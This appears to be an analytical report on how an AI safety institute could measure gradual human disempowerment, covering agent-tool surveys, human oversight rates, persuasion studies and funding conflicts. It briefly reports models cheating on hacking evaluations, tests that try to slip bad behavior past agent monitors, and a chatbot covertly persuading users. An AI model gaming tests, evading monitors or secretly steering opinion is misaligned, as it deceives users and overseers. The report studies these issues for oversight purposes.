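| Subject | What a model can do or tends to do | How people and institutions act, and who decides |
| Unit of analysis | One model's attempt at one task | A person, office, company or country |
| Sampling | Testers write the tasks and can run all of them | Researchers draw a sample from a list, and some people refuse |
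| Repeatability | Thousands of reruns under the same conditions | Each year happens once |
| Cause and effect | Change one setting and run the test again | Compare groups that may differ in many ways |
| Validity | Does the score reflect an ability? | Does the figure reflect influence? |

A finding about one unit of analysis, such as a conversation, may not hold for another, such as a country. *Who's in Charge?* looks for "situational disempowerment" in people's conversations with AI assistants, and distinguishes it from the more permanent, structural disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A country could have few troubling conversations and still leave most of its welfare decisions to software that claimants never talk to.

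Rerunning tests has also given evaluators the habit of writing a harder test once models master the old one. That habit would spoil a statistical series, where statisticians may keep an imperfect question for decades so that results stay comparable over time.

Causes are easier to establish in a laboratory, but they can also be found outside it. If a ministry planned to introduce AI in all 80 of its offices, it could choose 40 at random to go first and compare them with the rest for a year. An evaluator would know how to design that trial but would need the ministry's agreement to run it.

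Testing models and measuring society have most in common on validity, which is whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. A model's score can be a correct count of the tasks it completed but a poor measure of its skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds a stored answer, for example, may get the same score as one that breaks into the system. AISI also found that letting agents use more computing power changed their measured ability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

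In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute conceded that model evaluation suffers from "immature measurement tools and protocols" and haphazard data analysis. Evaluators who have learned from these problems to distrust their own scores are useful in any field where the measures are new, even though a skeptic could see the same problems as a reason not to start on a second immature field.

Influence is harder to define than hacking skill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates effective human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but says that any assessment depends on judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. By its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and any realistic way of getting it back. For example, a council that lets AI issue parking fines but could take the job back next month has given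 up very little influence.

Figures on AI adoption are weak evidence of disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, points out that programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost power in any important sense and may be getting more of what they want.

### Which skills carry over

Experiment design carries over well, and so do some of AISI's statistical methods. AISI has developed statistical models that combine limited results from many related tests to produce more reliable estimates for each. The same approach would suit a study of small local offices, each with too few cases to analyze on its own.

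Automated text analysis may be the most valuable skill to carry over. AISI uses language models to grade answers and examine long records of agents' actions, and it has published a method for checking how reliable these graders are. A ministry with a million written decisions could use the same techniques to find the ones that give no reason of their own. Early knowledge of new AI abilities carries over too, as the argument from lead time assumes.

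Measuring society also requires skills that testing models doesn't teach. A survey needs a sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw their sample. Statistical offices maintain lists of addresses and businesses, but nobody has a list of all AI agents. A long panel study, which follows the same people for years, depends on keeping them from dropping out. Testers have little reason to learn how to do this, since the models they study are out of date within months.

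National accounting, the set of rules statisticians use to calculate a country's income, is another specialty. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the longer version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues call for a measure of AI's share of gross domestic product, separate from the shares of labor and capital. The accounts currently record whatever an AI system earns as its owner's income. To separate AI's share, statisticians would need a rule for dividing output between, for example, an architect and the AI model she designs with. Knowing how well the model draws would help little in choosing that rule.

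Studying institutions means finding out how rules, budgets and careers affect what officials do. An institute can hire people who know how to do this, and AISI already employs some social scientists. But the institute would then be building a second organization, and its model testers could give little help.

### AISI's study of 177,000 agent tools

The best evidence on how far the skills carry over is AISI's study *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). It examined 177,436 tools to find out what AI agents were doing. Agents need these tools to do anything outside their own conversations, such as sending an email, editing a file or moving money.

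#### Gathering and sorting the tools

Developers publish many tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in packages called servers. These follow the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then used a language model to help remove documentation, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers.

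Using a scheme from the US center, the model also labeled each tool as a perception tool (which reads data), a reasoning tool (which analyzes data), or an action tool (which changes something outside the agent). It also matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O*NET, the catalog that AISI used in its productivity pilot. Because the list was too long for any model to process at once, the model first picked one of 12 broad areas, then a cluster within that area, then a single task.

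Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labeled samples of 100 items without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's 81 percent of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 78 percent of the time on a server's broad area of work. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the model had put 68 percent of servers in software and information technology, and always giving that answer would have matched it almost as often.

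#### The trend

Stein used monthly downloads to estimate which tools were popular. Action tools rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Software development accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. AISI did this work with the Bank of England, which wants early warning of agents that move money.

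Public listings can provide such warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

#### What the listings cannot show

Downloads count installations, and Stein could not see whether anyone used the tools afterwards. Only a fifth of the servers had download figures, and these omitted private tools and tools that run remotely. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

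The counting method could also exaggerate the trend. Stein treated each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has 20 tools for controlling a browser and five for reading pages, each download adds 20 uses to the action total, even if the person who installed it only wanted to read pages. In one of the two download registries, 13 servers accounted for 79 percent of downloads, so the rise in action tools may partly reflect the success of a few products.

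Even the number of tools depends on how researchers count. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, August 2026) reports that the software company Island examined 475,865 tools in 33,563 server builds. That is about 14 tools per build, compared with nine per server in Stein's data, so growth in the number of servers cannot explain the whole difference in tool counts. AISI's own figures also differ slightly. Its summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share of action tools as 24 percent, while the study gives 27, perhaps because the two use different data. Statistical offices publish revision notes so that readers can tell a correction from a real change.

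The most important information missing from the download data is how much power each agent has. Stein explains that an agent's tools determine what it can do and its settings determine how often it must ask permission. One company may require a manager to approve every payment its agent proposes and another may let the same agent spend freely, but each counts as one download in the data.

The measure may not stay useful for long either. A tool that operates a browser could be filing taxes or ordering lunch, so the more agents rely on such tools, the less researchers can learn from the listings about particular sectors. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start making their own tools as they need them. By February 2026, 62 percent of new servers showed signs that AI had helped create them.

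AISI's skills therefore carried over unevenly. The classification was careful, and Stein reported how well it worked. The sample was weaker, because nobody knows what population the public listings represent. Stein recommends using the listings for early scanning, followed by surveys, interviews and usage data from developers. Surveys of regulated companies are slow and expensive, but they can establish who is using an agent and for what.

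### A benefits office that overrules 2 percent of recommendations

How often officials overrule AI is a more direct indicator of human influence. Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 cases a year, and an AI system recommends an outcome in 60,000 of them. If officials reject 1,200 of those recommendations, the office's records would show that they overrule the AI 2 percent of the time.

These figures fit two very different offices:

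| | Accurate AI, attentive officials | Error-prone AI, deferential officials |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that officials reject | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Wrong recommendations that officials accept | 300 | 4,800 |
| Overrule rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |

Counting more cases would not separate the two offices, because the records don't show which recommendations were wrong. An evaluator could tell them apart by having each office mix 500 fictitious cases with known mistakes into its officials' normal work. Attentive officials would reject about 400 of them and deferential officials about 100. With 500 cases, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way. Fifty cases would be enough to distinguish these two offices, but 500 could also reveal a ten-point decline in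 the rejection rate from one year to the next.

The result also helps estimate how accurate the AI is. If officials catch 20 percent of errors and have corrected 1,200, the AI probably made about 6,000. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that every rejection was justified. The office could check the second assumption by having experts decide a sample of the 1,200 cases again. If half the rejections were mistakes, officials would have made only 600 real corrections, and the estimate would fall to 3,000 errors.

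The share of errors caught also gives a rough estimate of how many cases people really decide. If officials spot every error in the cases they check, a rate of 20 percent means that they check 12,000 of the 60,000 recommendations. Adding the 40,000 cases in which the AI makes no recommendation, people would be exercising judgment in 52,000 cases. If the AI made recommendations in 80 percent of cases the following year and officials still caught 20 percent of the errors, people would be exercising judgment in only 36,000 cases, even though the overrule rate was still 2 percent.

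The counts come from the ministry's own records, provided its software stores the AI's recommendation separately from the final decision. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes planting errors to find out whether human overseers are merely "rubber-stamping" what AI decides. This is an evaluator's skill, and AISI already tests the systems that companies use to monitor AI agents in a very similar way, by trying to get bad behavior past them.

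#### Evidence from real offices

Something close to this test happened by accident. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child welfare service where call workers decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse needed investigation. The service's risk-scoring tool had miscalculated some scores, and the workers often overrode the faulty ones. They could see the correct case history, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers trained with the tool might do worse, which is a reason to repeat the test every few years.

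Poland's job centers had a less encouraging experience. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics suggested that they overrode fewer than 1 in 100 results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This was mostly because they lacked time to consider each decision and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override, not because they were convinced the software was accurate. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of local job centers called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted to change the system.

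Planted errors would have shown that Polish clerks let mistakes through, but not why. Better training could help clerks who miss errors, but if clerks notice errors and stay silent, their management needs to change. A reply to the forum post criticizes the method for overlooking incentives such as fear of liability. Researchers have to interview clerks and study the organization to discover those incentives. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) uses this approach to trace the behind-the-scenes decisions that shaped the Polish algorithm.

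Generative AI could make the problem worse. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that when AI drafts a decision, approving it becomes easy but checking it becomes difficult. The system may also determine which facts reach the official. A good test would therefore include cases in which the AI's summary omits something important that is still in the file, because an official who reads only the summary can't catch the omission.

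British law already makes a similar distinction. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the data protection regulator (the ICO), defines a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. In one of its examples, a hiring manager clicks to reject a job applicant because of a low automated score, and the click alone does not count as meaningful involvement. The regulator has found that organizations apply the standard inconsistently (ICO, 2026). The share of errors that human reviewers catch would give it firmer evidence of whether their involvement is meaningful.

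#### Formal power and real influence

RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take a more mathematical approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They propose measuring which groups have enough power to settle a decision, how small such a group can be, and who belongs to it.

Suppose five people on a grants committee decide by majority, so any three of them can settle a question. There are ten groups of three. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of those ten groups consists entirely of people, and three consist of one person and both AI systems. People have lost some of their power even though the voting rule has not changed.

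This works well where AI has a formal vote. But in the benefits office, any official may overrule the AI, so an analysis of the rules alone would show people in full control. Moon and Boudreaux recognize that AI can also gain power by shaping which options reach people, but measuring that requires evidence of behavior, such as how officials respond to planted errors.

They also recommend testing whether an organization could restore human decision-making if it had to. The benefits office could switch off the AI for one week each year and compare the officials' accuracy with what it was before the office adopted the AI. If accuracy had fallen from 95 to 80 percent, the office would be losing its ability to return to human decision-making. Evaluators could design and score this exercise too.

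### Spending without supervision

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision. This would show whether people are letting AI decide what to buy, which employment figures cannot show.

The choice of measure affects the result. A company might make 10,000 payments a month, worth £5 million, of which AI agents make 1,500, worth £50,000, without anyone's approval. Unsupervised agents would then account for 15 percent of the payments but only 1 percent of the money. A monitor should publish both figures, because agents will probably take over small purchases first, and a rise in their share of the money would mean that companies were trusting them with larger ones.

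Banks and card companies hold the payment records but usually can't tell whether a person or an agent approved a purchase. The buyer's approval records would show that. The best method is probably for a statistical office to survey businesses regularly and check the results against detailed records from a smaller group of companies. Financial regulators could collect the data from the firms they supervise. Stein suggests they also examine whether agents' transactions cluster in particular markets or at particular times, which could threaten financial stability.

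An institute could help define the terms. Stein has already used a language model to sort payment tools by autonomy, from those that only read account information to those that pay directly, and people agreed with the model's labels 83 percent of the time. The institute could also send faulty invoices to companies that had volunteered for a test and see whether a person stopped any of them. But it could not decide alone what counts as supervision. If a manager approves a monthly budget and an agent chooses how to spend it, economists and accountants may reasonably disagree about who made the decision.

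### The human share of what people read and watch

For culture, *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measuring how much widely consumed content comes from people and how much from AI. Social media platforms, streaming services and audience research companies know what people watch and read, but may not know whether people or AI made it. Every quarter, a media regulator or statistical office could sample the most popular items, give more weight to those with larger audiences, and estimate what share came mainly from AI.

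That estimate would depend on detection software, which becomes less accurate as AI improves. Suppose that AI made 100 items in a sample of 1,000. A detector that catches 90 percent of AI content and wrongly flags 5 percent of human work would flag 135 items, 90 correctly and 45 by mistake. A year later, AI makes 150 of the 1,000, but the detector catches only 60 percent of the newer models' output. It now flags about 133 items, so the published figure falls slightly even though AI's share has grown by half.

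Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the second year this gives (13.25 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or 15 percent, which is right. But the correction works only with up-to-date error rates. An institute could supply them by generating fresh material with the newest models each quarter and running the detector on it. Few media regulators could do this as well as an institute, and the work requires no knowledge of audiences.

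Detectors can also disagree because they measure different things. Stein checked 197 software projects in two ways. A commercial detector found that AI had probably written the documentation of 43 percent, while traces in the projects' histories pointed to AI coding tools in 28 percent. The two methods agreed on only 53 percent of the projects. Both could be right, since a programmer may write the code by hand and have a chatbot write the documentation.

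Even a perfect count of AI-made content would be a doubtful measure of AI's influence on opinion. A columnist may take every argument from a chatbot but type the column themselves, and a filmmaker may use AI to carry out an idea that is entirely their own. The count would show how much of culture AI produces, but finding out whether AI-made content changes minds would take experiments with people.

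### What a testing body could usefully do

An AI safety institute is best suited to the checks needed to interpret figures that other organisations collect. It could write the planted errors for the benefits office, measure how often AI detectors fail, and help define what counts as an unsupervised payment. Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to develop "agency evaluations", which would test whether an AI system reduces the number of people with real power over a decision. This work would also suit a testing body. A small team that knows current models well could do these jobs.

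Ministries, statistical offices and regulators should still collect the regular counts, and they or outside researchers should do the interviews that explain a result. An institute that tried to do everything might choose indicators that suit its tools. For example, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. AISI could probably score every act of Parliament quickly, but statutes were hard to read long before AI, and the score would be weak evidence of who had actually written them.

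## What large human studies of persuasion and reliance can show about society

Experiments on people who use AI fall between testing a model and measuring a society. Researchers who compare randomly assigned groups, as in AISI's productivity pilot, can show that AI changed what people thought or did. But they don't learn how many people elsewhere use AI in the same way, which a monitor of society would also need to know.

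AISI's researchers have worked on several of the largest studies. Most concern political persuasion, and a few concern advice, companionship and emotional reliance.

### Persuasion in a single conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. The models argued for a total of 707 set positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position they argued for.

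Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, which further shapes how a model behaves, could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. In one method, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the chatbot sent the one rated most likely to persuade. This made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so a group without much money could probably build a similarly persuasive chatbot.

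When told to use facts and evidence, models moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive choices would move opinion by 15.9 points and get 30 percent of its claims wrong. The errors may result from making so many claims, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

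A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The participants were paid online volunteers, not a representative sample, though weighting the results by age, sex and education changed little. A bigger problem is that few people would spend nine minutes arguing about tax policy with a chatbot unless someone paid them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on what AI persuasion can do in practice. Other teams have found large effects under similar conditions. According to heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*, experiments before elections in several countries moved preferences by 10 points in some cases.

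### Expert persuaders and real petitions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that, across 6,923 participants, AI moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it can produce. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to similar lengths and speeds, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it.

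In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Much of the effect of one conversation therefore fades within a year, but nobody has yet established whether regular conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, they used AI models to urge participants to sign real petitions, on issues such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

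The strategies that changed attitudes most did not win the most petition signatures. Arguing from facts, for example, was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but it won extra signatures mainly from people who already did. A monitor that relied on opinion polls could miss a campaign like this, because supporters would become more active while the polls stayed flat. However, signing a petition is easy, and AI may have less influence over harder or riskier actions.

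### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The most serious challenge to using these results as a guide to society came in November 2026, with the paper *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For one group, the chatbot began to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups kept the normal chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

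Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single conversation with open persuasion moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Hidden persuasion did so little partly because few people encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen an argument about basic income. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the chatbot, which raised the share to 60 percent, but the subject still came up in only 3.4 percent of conversations. When it did, the chatbot usually mentioned it briefly. The sentences that named basic income totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the conversation where the persuasion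 was open. Participants also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues confirm the earlier finding that AI persuades well once someone is in a persuasive conversation, but they also show that such conversations are rare even when a company tries to create them. A determined company might do better, since it could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, and could try to persuade its users over years. Even so, given these results, it is hard to treat a 10-point shift in a paid experiment as a forecast for an electorate.

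### Voters who ask chatbots about politics

People also consult chatbots that have not been instructed to persuade them. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimated that as many as 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice. When respondents were asked for their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, 9 percent included chatbots and 54 percent included television. If a later survey switched from one measure of chatbot use to the other, the difference between the measures could be mistaken for a change in use.

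The team, most of them at AISI, then ran an experiment in which 1,147 people researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to flatter some users or push others towards one side, and this made no difference either. That is surprising given the persuasion studies. The most likely explanation is that participants were looking up facts on several questions rather than debating one policy with the model.

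The study covered one election, four topics and short sessions, with chatbots that mostly could not search the web. Its results have some support from the United States, where Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found in two nationally representative experiments that people learned about as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, a preprint on participants in India and elsewhere, reports, however, that people who got their news through GPT-4o thought they had learned more but were worse at spotting misinformation. If that holds more widely, a monitor should not rely on asking people how well informed they feel.

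### Advice, companionship and emotional support

Researchers know less about reliance on AI in private life. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to their users, describes a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues. After 20-minute conversations with AI, participants reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

People can follow a chatbot's advice without relying on it. Someone who changes jobs after asking a chatbot, two friends and a former manager can still draw on plenty of independent judgment. *Tailored to you* reviews other research in which people adopted AI's moral advice less often when it came with bad reasons, which suggests that they use some judgment. But language models flatter people more than human advisers do, and flattering advice can change how people feel about their relationships. To measure reliance, researchers would have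 to ask participants what they checked and whom they would otherwise have consulted.

Studies of AI companionship need to run longer, because attachment may take weeks to form. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), another AISI-linked study, adjusted one model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was formal and distant to one that acted eager for a relationship. The researchers checked with 297 people that users noticed the difference and that the model still wrote coherently, then ran two large randomized trials with different amounts of contact. This design let them separate the effect of a warmer chatbot from the effect of using any chatbot more often.

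The same researchers scored 100 existing models for relationship-seeking behavior. An institute could easily repeat that test for every major release and publish the trend. The trend would show whether companies were selling warmer chatbots, but not whether more people had come to depend on them.

Measuring how many people depend on AI requires surveying the public. AISI included a survey of emotional use in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, alongside two years of model evaluations. In another British survey, of 750 people, the Bennett School at Cambridge (2025) reported that nearly 1 in 20 relied on AI for emotional support. About 1 in 5 had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend, and 1 in 50 had chosen an AI companion's company over a real person's. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the share of people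 who depend on AI, so the estimate varies greatly with the question asked.

A sample of 750 is also too small to follow a trend. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each round to reliably detect a rise from 5 to 6 percent.

### From a trial to a population

A rough estimate of AI's effect on public opinion multiplies four numbers:

population shift = shift per conversation × share of people exposed × share of the effect that lasts × share that opposing messages do not cancel

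A central estimate can use a shift of 9.4 points per conversation, the average in the *Science* study. It can set the share of people exposed at 13 percent, based on the survey of UK voters. This is a high estimate because it treats everyone who looked up political information as if a chatbot had argued with them, all on the same issue and for the same side. The share of the shift that lasts can be set at 39 percent, the midpoint of what remained after a month. None of these studies measured how much opposing messages cancel out, so the estimate assumes 50 percent.

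| Case | Calculation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 9.4 × 13% × 39% × 50% | 0.24 |
| Most persuasive AI | 15.9 × 13% × 39% × 50% | 0.40 |
| 1% exposed (assumption) | 9.4 × 1% × 39% × 50% | 0.02 |
| 60% exposed (assumption) | 9.4 × 60% × 39% × 50% | 1.10 |
| 14% lasts, as after five to ten months | 9.4 × 13% × 14% × 50% | 0.09 |
| Opposing messages cancel 90% (assumption) | 9.4 × 13% × 39% × 10% | 0.05 |
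| No opposing messages (assumption) | 9.4 × 13% × 39% × 100% | 0.48 |
| Lowest value of every term | 9.4 × 1% × 14% × 10% | 0.001 |
| Highest value of every term | 15.9 × 60% × 39% × 100% | 3.7 |

The highest answer is almost 3,000 times the lowest. Persuasiveness and persistence, which experiments measure well, account for a factor of only about five. Exposure and opposing messages account for a factor of 600, and researchers can learn about those only by studying society. Another very large persuasion trial would therefore do little to narrow the range.

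These points are on a scale of agreement, so 0.24 does not mean that 0.24 percent of voters change sides. The number of changed votes depends on how many people are close to undecided.

The field experiment provides a check on the formula. The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and the hidden instructions raised the share of people who met a persuasive argument by 51 percentage points. If 39 percent of the effect lasted, the formula would predict a shift of 0.36 × 0.51 × 0.39, or 0.07 standard deviations. The measured shift was 0.034, about half as much. The formula overstates the effect here because it assumes that a passing remark persuades as much as a full conversation.

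Campaigns also have to pay to reach people with chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including that cost, persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, against $100 by traditional methods. A campaign that persuaded 100,000 voters at those prices would save between $2.6 million and $5.2 million. That would be a real advantage, but the researchers doubt that chatbots will be a substantial threat to democracy until campaigns can reach far more people with them.

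### What the calculation leaves out

The formula measures how far opinion moves, but not who moves it. Suppose two parties use equally persuasive chatbots and their effects cancel out. Opinion has not shifted, but both parties now depend on the company that supplies the model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access. They also raise the more hopeful possibility that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. Opinion surveys could show the same results in both cases.

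Model testing would help here, because a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to favor one side has to change what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues therefore suggest that outsiders could catch it by auditing the answers. AISI could ask the main chatbots the same thousand political questions every week and look for sudden changes in their answers.

The formula also leaves out feedback between people and institutions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, found that seeking information, writing and processing documents made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. Much of this was practical work, such as dealing with public offices. Suppose claimants use AI to write longer appeals and a benefits office uses AI to summarize them. Officials then read fewer appeals themselves, which gives claimants a reason to let AI write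 whatever the summarizing system picks up best. Citizens and officials end up with less direct contact, even though nobody's political opinions have been changed. A persuasion trial cannot detect this because it does not include the benefits office.

The last gap will grow as AI spreads. A trial needs a group that does not receive the treatment, and soon there may not be one. If everyday AI use had already moved everyone's opinion by five points, and one more conversation moved it by another point, a trial would find an effect of one point. The voter study already had a version of this problem, because its comparison group used search engines, which increasingly offer AI summaries.

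Researchers could pay volunteers to give up AI for a month, but the volunteers would still read AI-written articles and talk to friends who use chatbots. Comparing towns or countries that adopted AI at different times would measure more of AI's total effect. But for the most popular uses of AI, researchers are running out of time to record a baseline.

### Panels, usage data and repeated studies

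A panel study could show whether people who start asking chatbots for advice later ask their friends less. It could not prove that the chatbots caused the change, since lonely people may be quicker to start using them. Researchers could get better evidence of cause by offering a free subscription to a randomly chosen part of the panel. Keeping people in a panel is difficult but possible. In the September 2026 follow-up, 69 percent of the people who had discussed policy issues answered again (2,782 of 4,055).

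Usage data would help estimate exposure, the most uncertain of the terms that anyone has tried to measure. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation.

These are shares of conversations, but the formula requires shares of people. If a typical user has 200 conversations a month, 0.51 percent could mean that everyone discusses the election about once a month, or that a few enthusiasts discuss it often. Panel members could agree to share their chat histories, which would show what share of people discuss it and reduce the need to ask companies for data.

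No institute appears to have committed to repeating any of these studies at fixed intervals. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the report "inaugural", which suggests more will follow, but a new edition need not repeat the survey of emotional use. The September follow-up measured how long the earlier effects lasted and did not draw a new sample of the public.

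The existing studies also differ too much to form a series. When instructed to argue from facts, AI moved UK adults by 10.6 points in the *Science* experiments and by 13.9 points, almost a third more, in the later contest with debaters. But the later study used different models, and its debaters had picked the issues on which they expected to be most persuasive. AISI would have to hold the issues and instructions fixed to find out how much of the increase came from better AI.

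## Whether an institute that depends on AI developers can publish unwelcome findings

An AI safety institute that wanted developers' records of how people use AI would have to ask for them, just as it now asks for unreleased models. If it published findings that hurt a developer's product, that developer might withhold the next year's data or its next model.

This conflict could distort what the public learns even if every published result were true. Suppose an institute completes 20 studies of dependence on AI, and half of them find harm. It publishes the 10 reassuring studies and 5 of the others at once, but delays the remaining 5 while it discusses them with developers. Readers would see harm in 5 of 15 studies, or a third, rather than half.

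### What the agreements contain

The British government made two agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025. One, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), is a general agreement on public services, science and security, published in full. The company agreed to give AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models and to exchange information on what AI can do and on its "real-world impacts", including economic effects. The two sides also planned joint research on societal resilience. The memorandum runs for 36 months but is not legally binding, so Google could stop sharing without breaching a contract.

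The memorandum would not by itself give AISI access to users' conversations, because the two sides agreed not to process personal data without a separate agreement. Google could still supply aggregate figures, such as the share of conversations about health. The memorandum contains nothing about who may review a draft or what AISI may publish.

The other agreement is a research partnership between AISI and Google DeepMind. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote on the company's behalf that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the partners would publish joint reports. The research would cover ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, AI that harms people's wellbeing while correctly following instructions, and AI's effects on the economy. For the economic work, researchers would simulate real tasks and have experts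 score them, to help predict changes in the labor market. AISI's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions the reasoning and economic research but not the wellbeing research, though its list may be incomplete.

Neither announcement explains what happens if the partners disagree about a result. A joint report normally appears only when all its authors accept it, so either side could delay one. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, asked William Isaac, a principal scientist at the company, how the partnership might affect AISI's objectivity. Isaac did not answer directly, but said that the research was separate from the company's other dealings with AISI, that neither side would pay the other, and that the researchers would publish their work for anyone to review.

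Isaac also said that the research would look at future questions rather than present models. That makes a damaging finding about a current product unlikely, whoever reviews the drafts. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) describes a similar problem for outside researchers. Developers control who gets access, so they can favor research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less.

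Less is public about AISI's agreement with Microsoft, announced in May 2026. According to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the partners will evaluate dangerous abilities and safeguards, and their work on societal resilience will examine how conversational AI interacts with users "in sensitive contexts". That could include conversations about debt or self-harm, where a bad result would embarrass Microsoft. Neither this announcement nor Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives any terms for usage data, draft reviews or publication. Microsoft promised to share what it learns, but did not say whether AISI could publish findings that Microsoft wanted to keep private.

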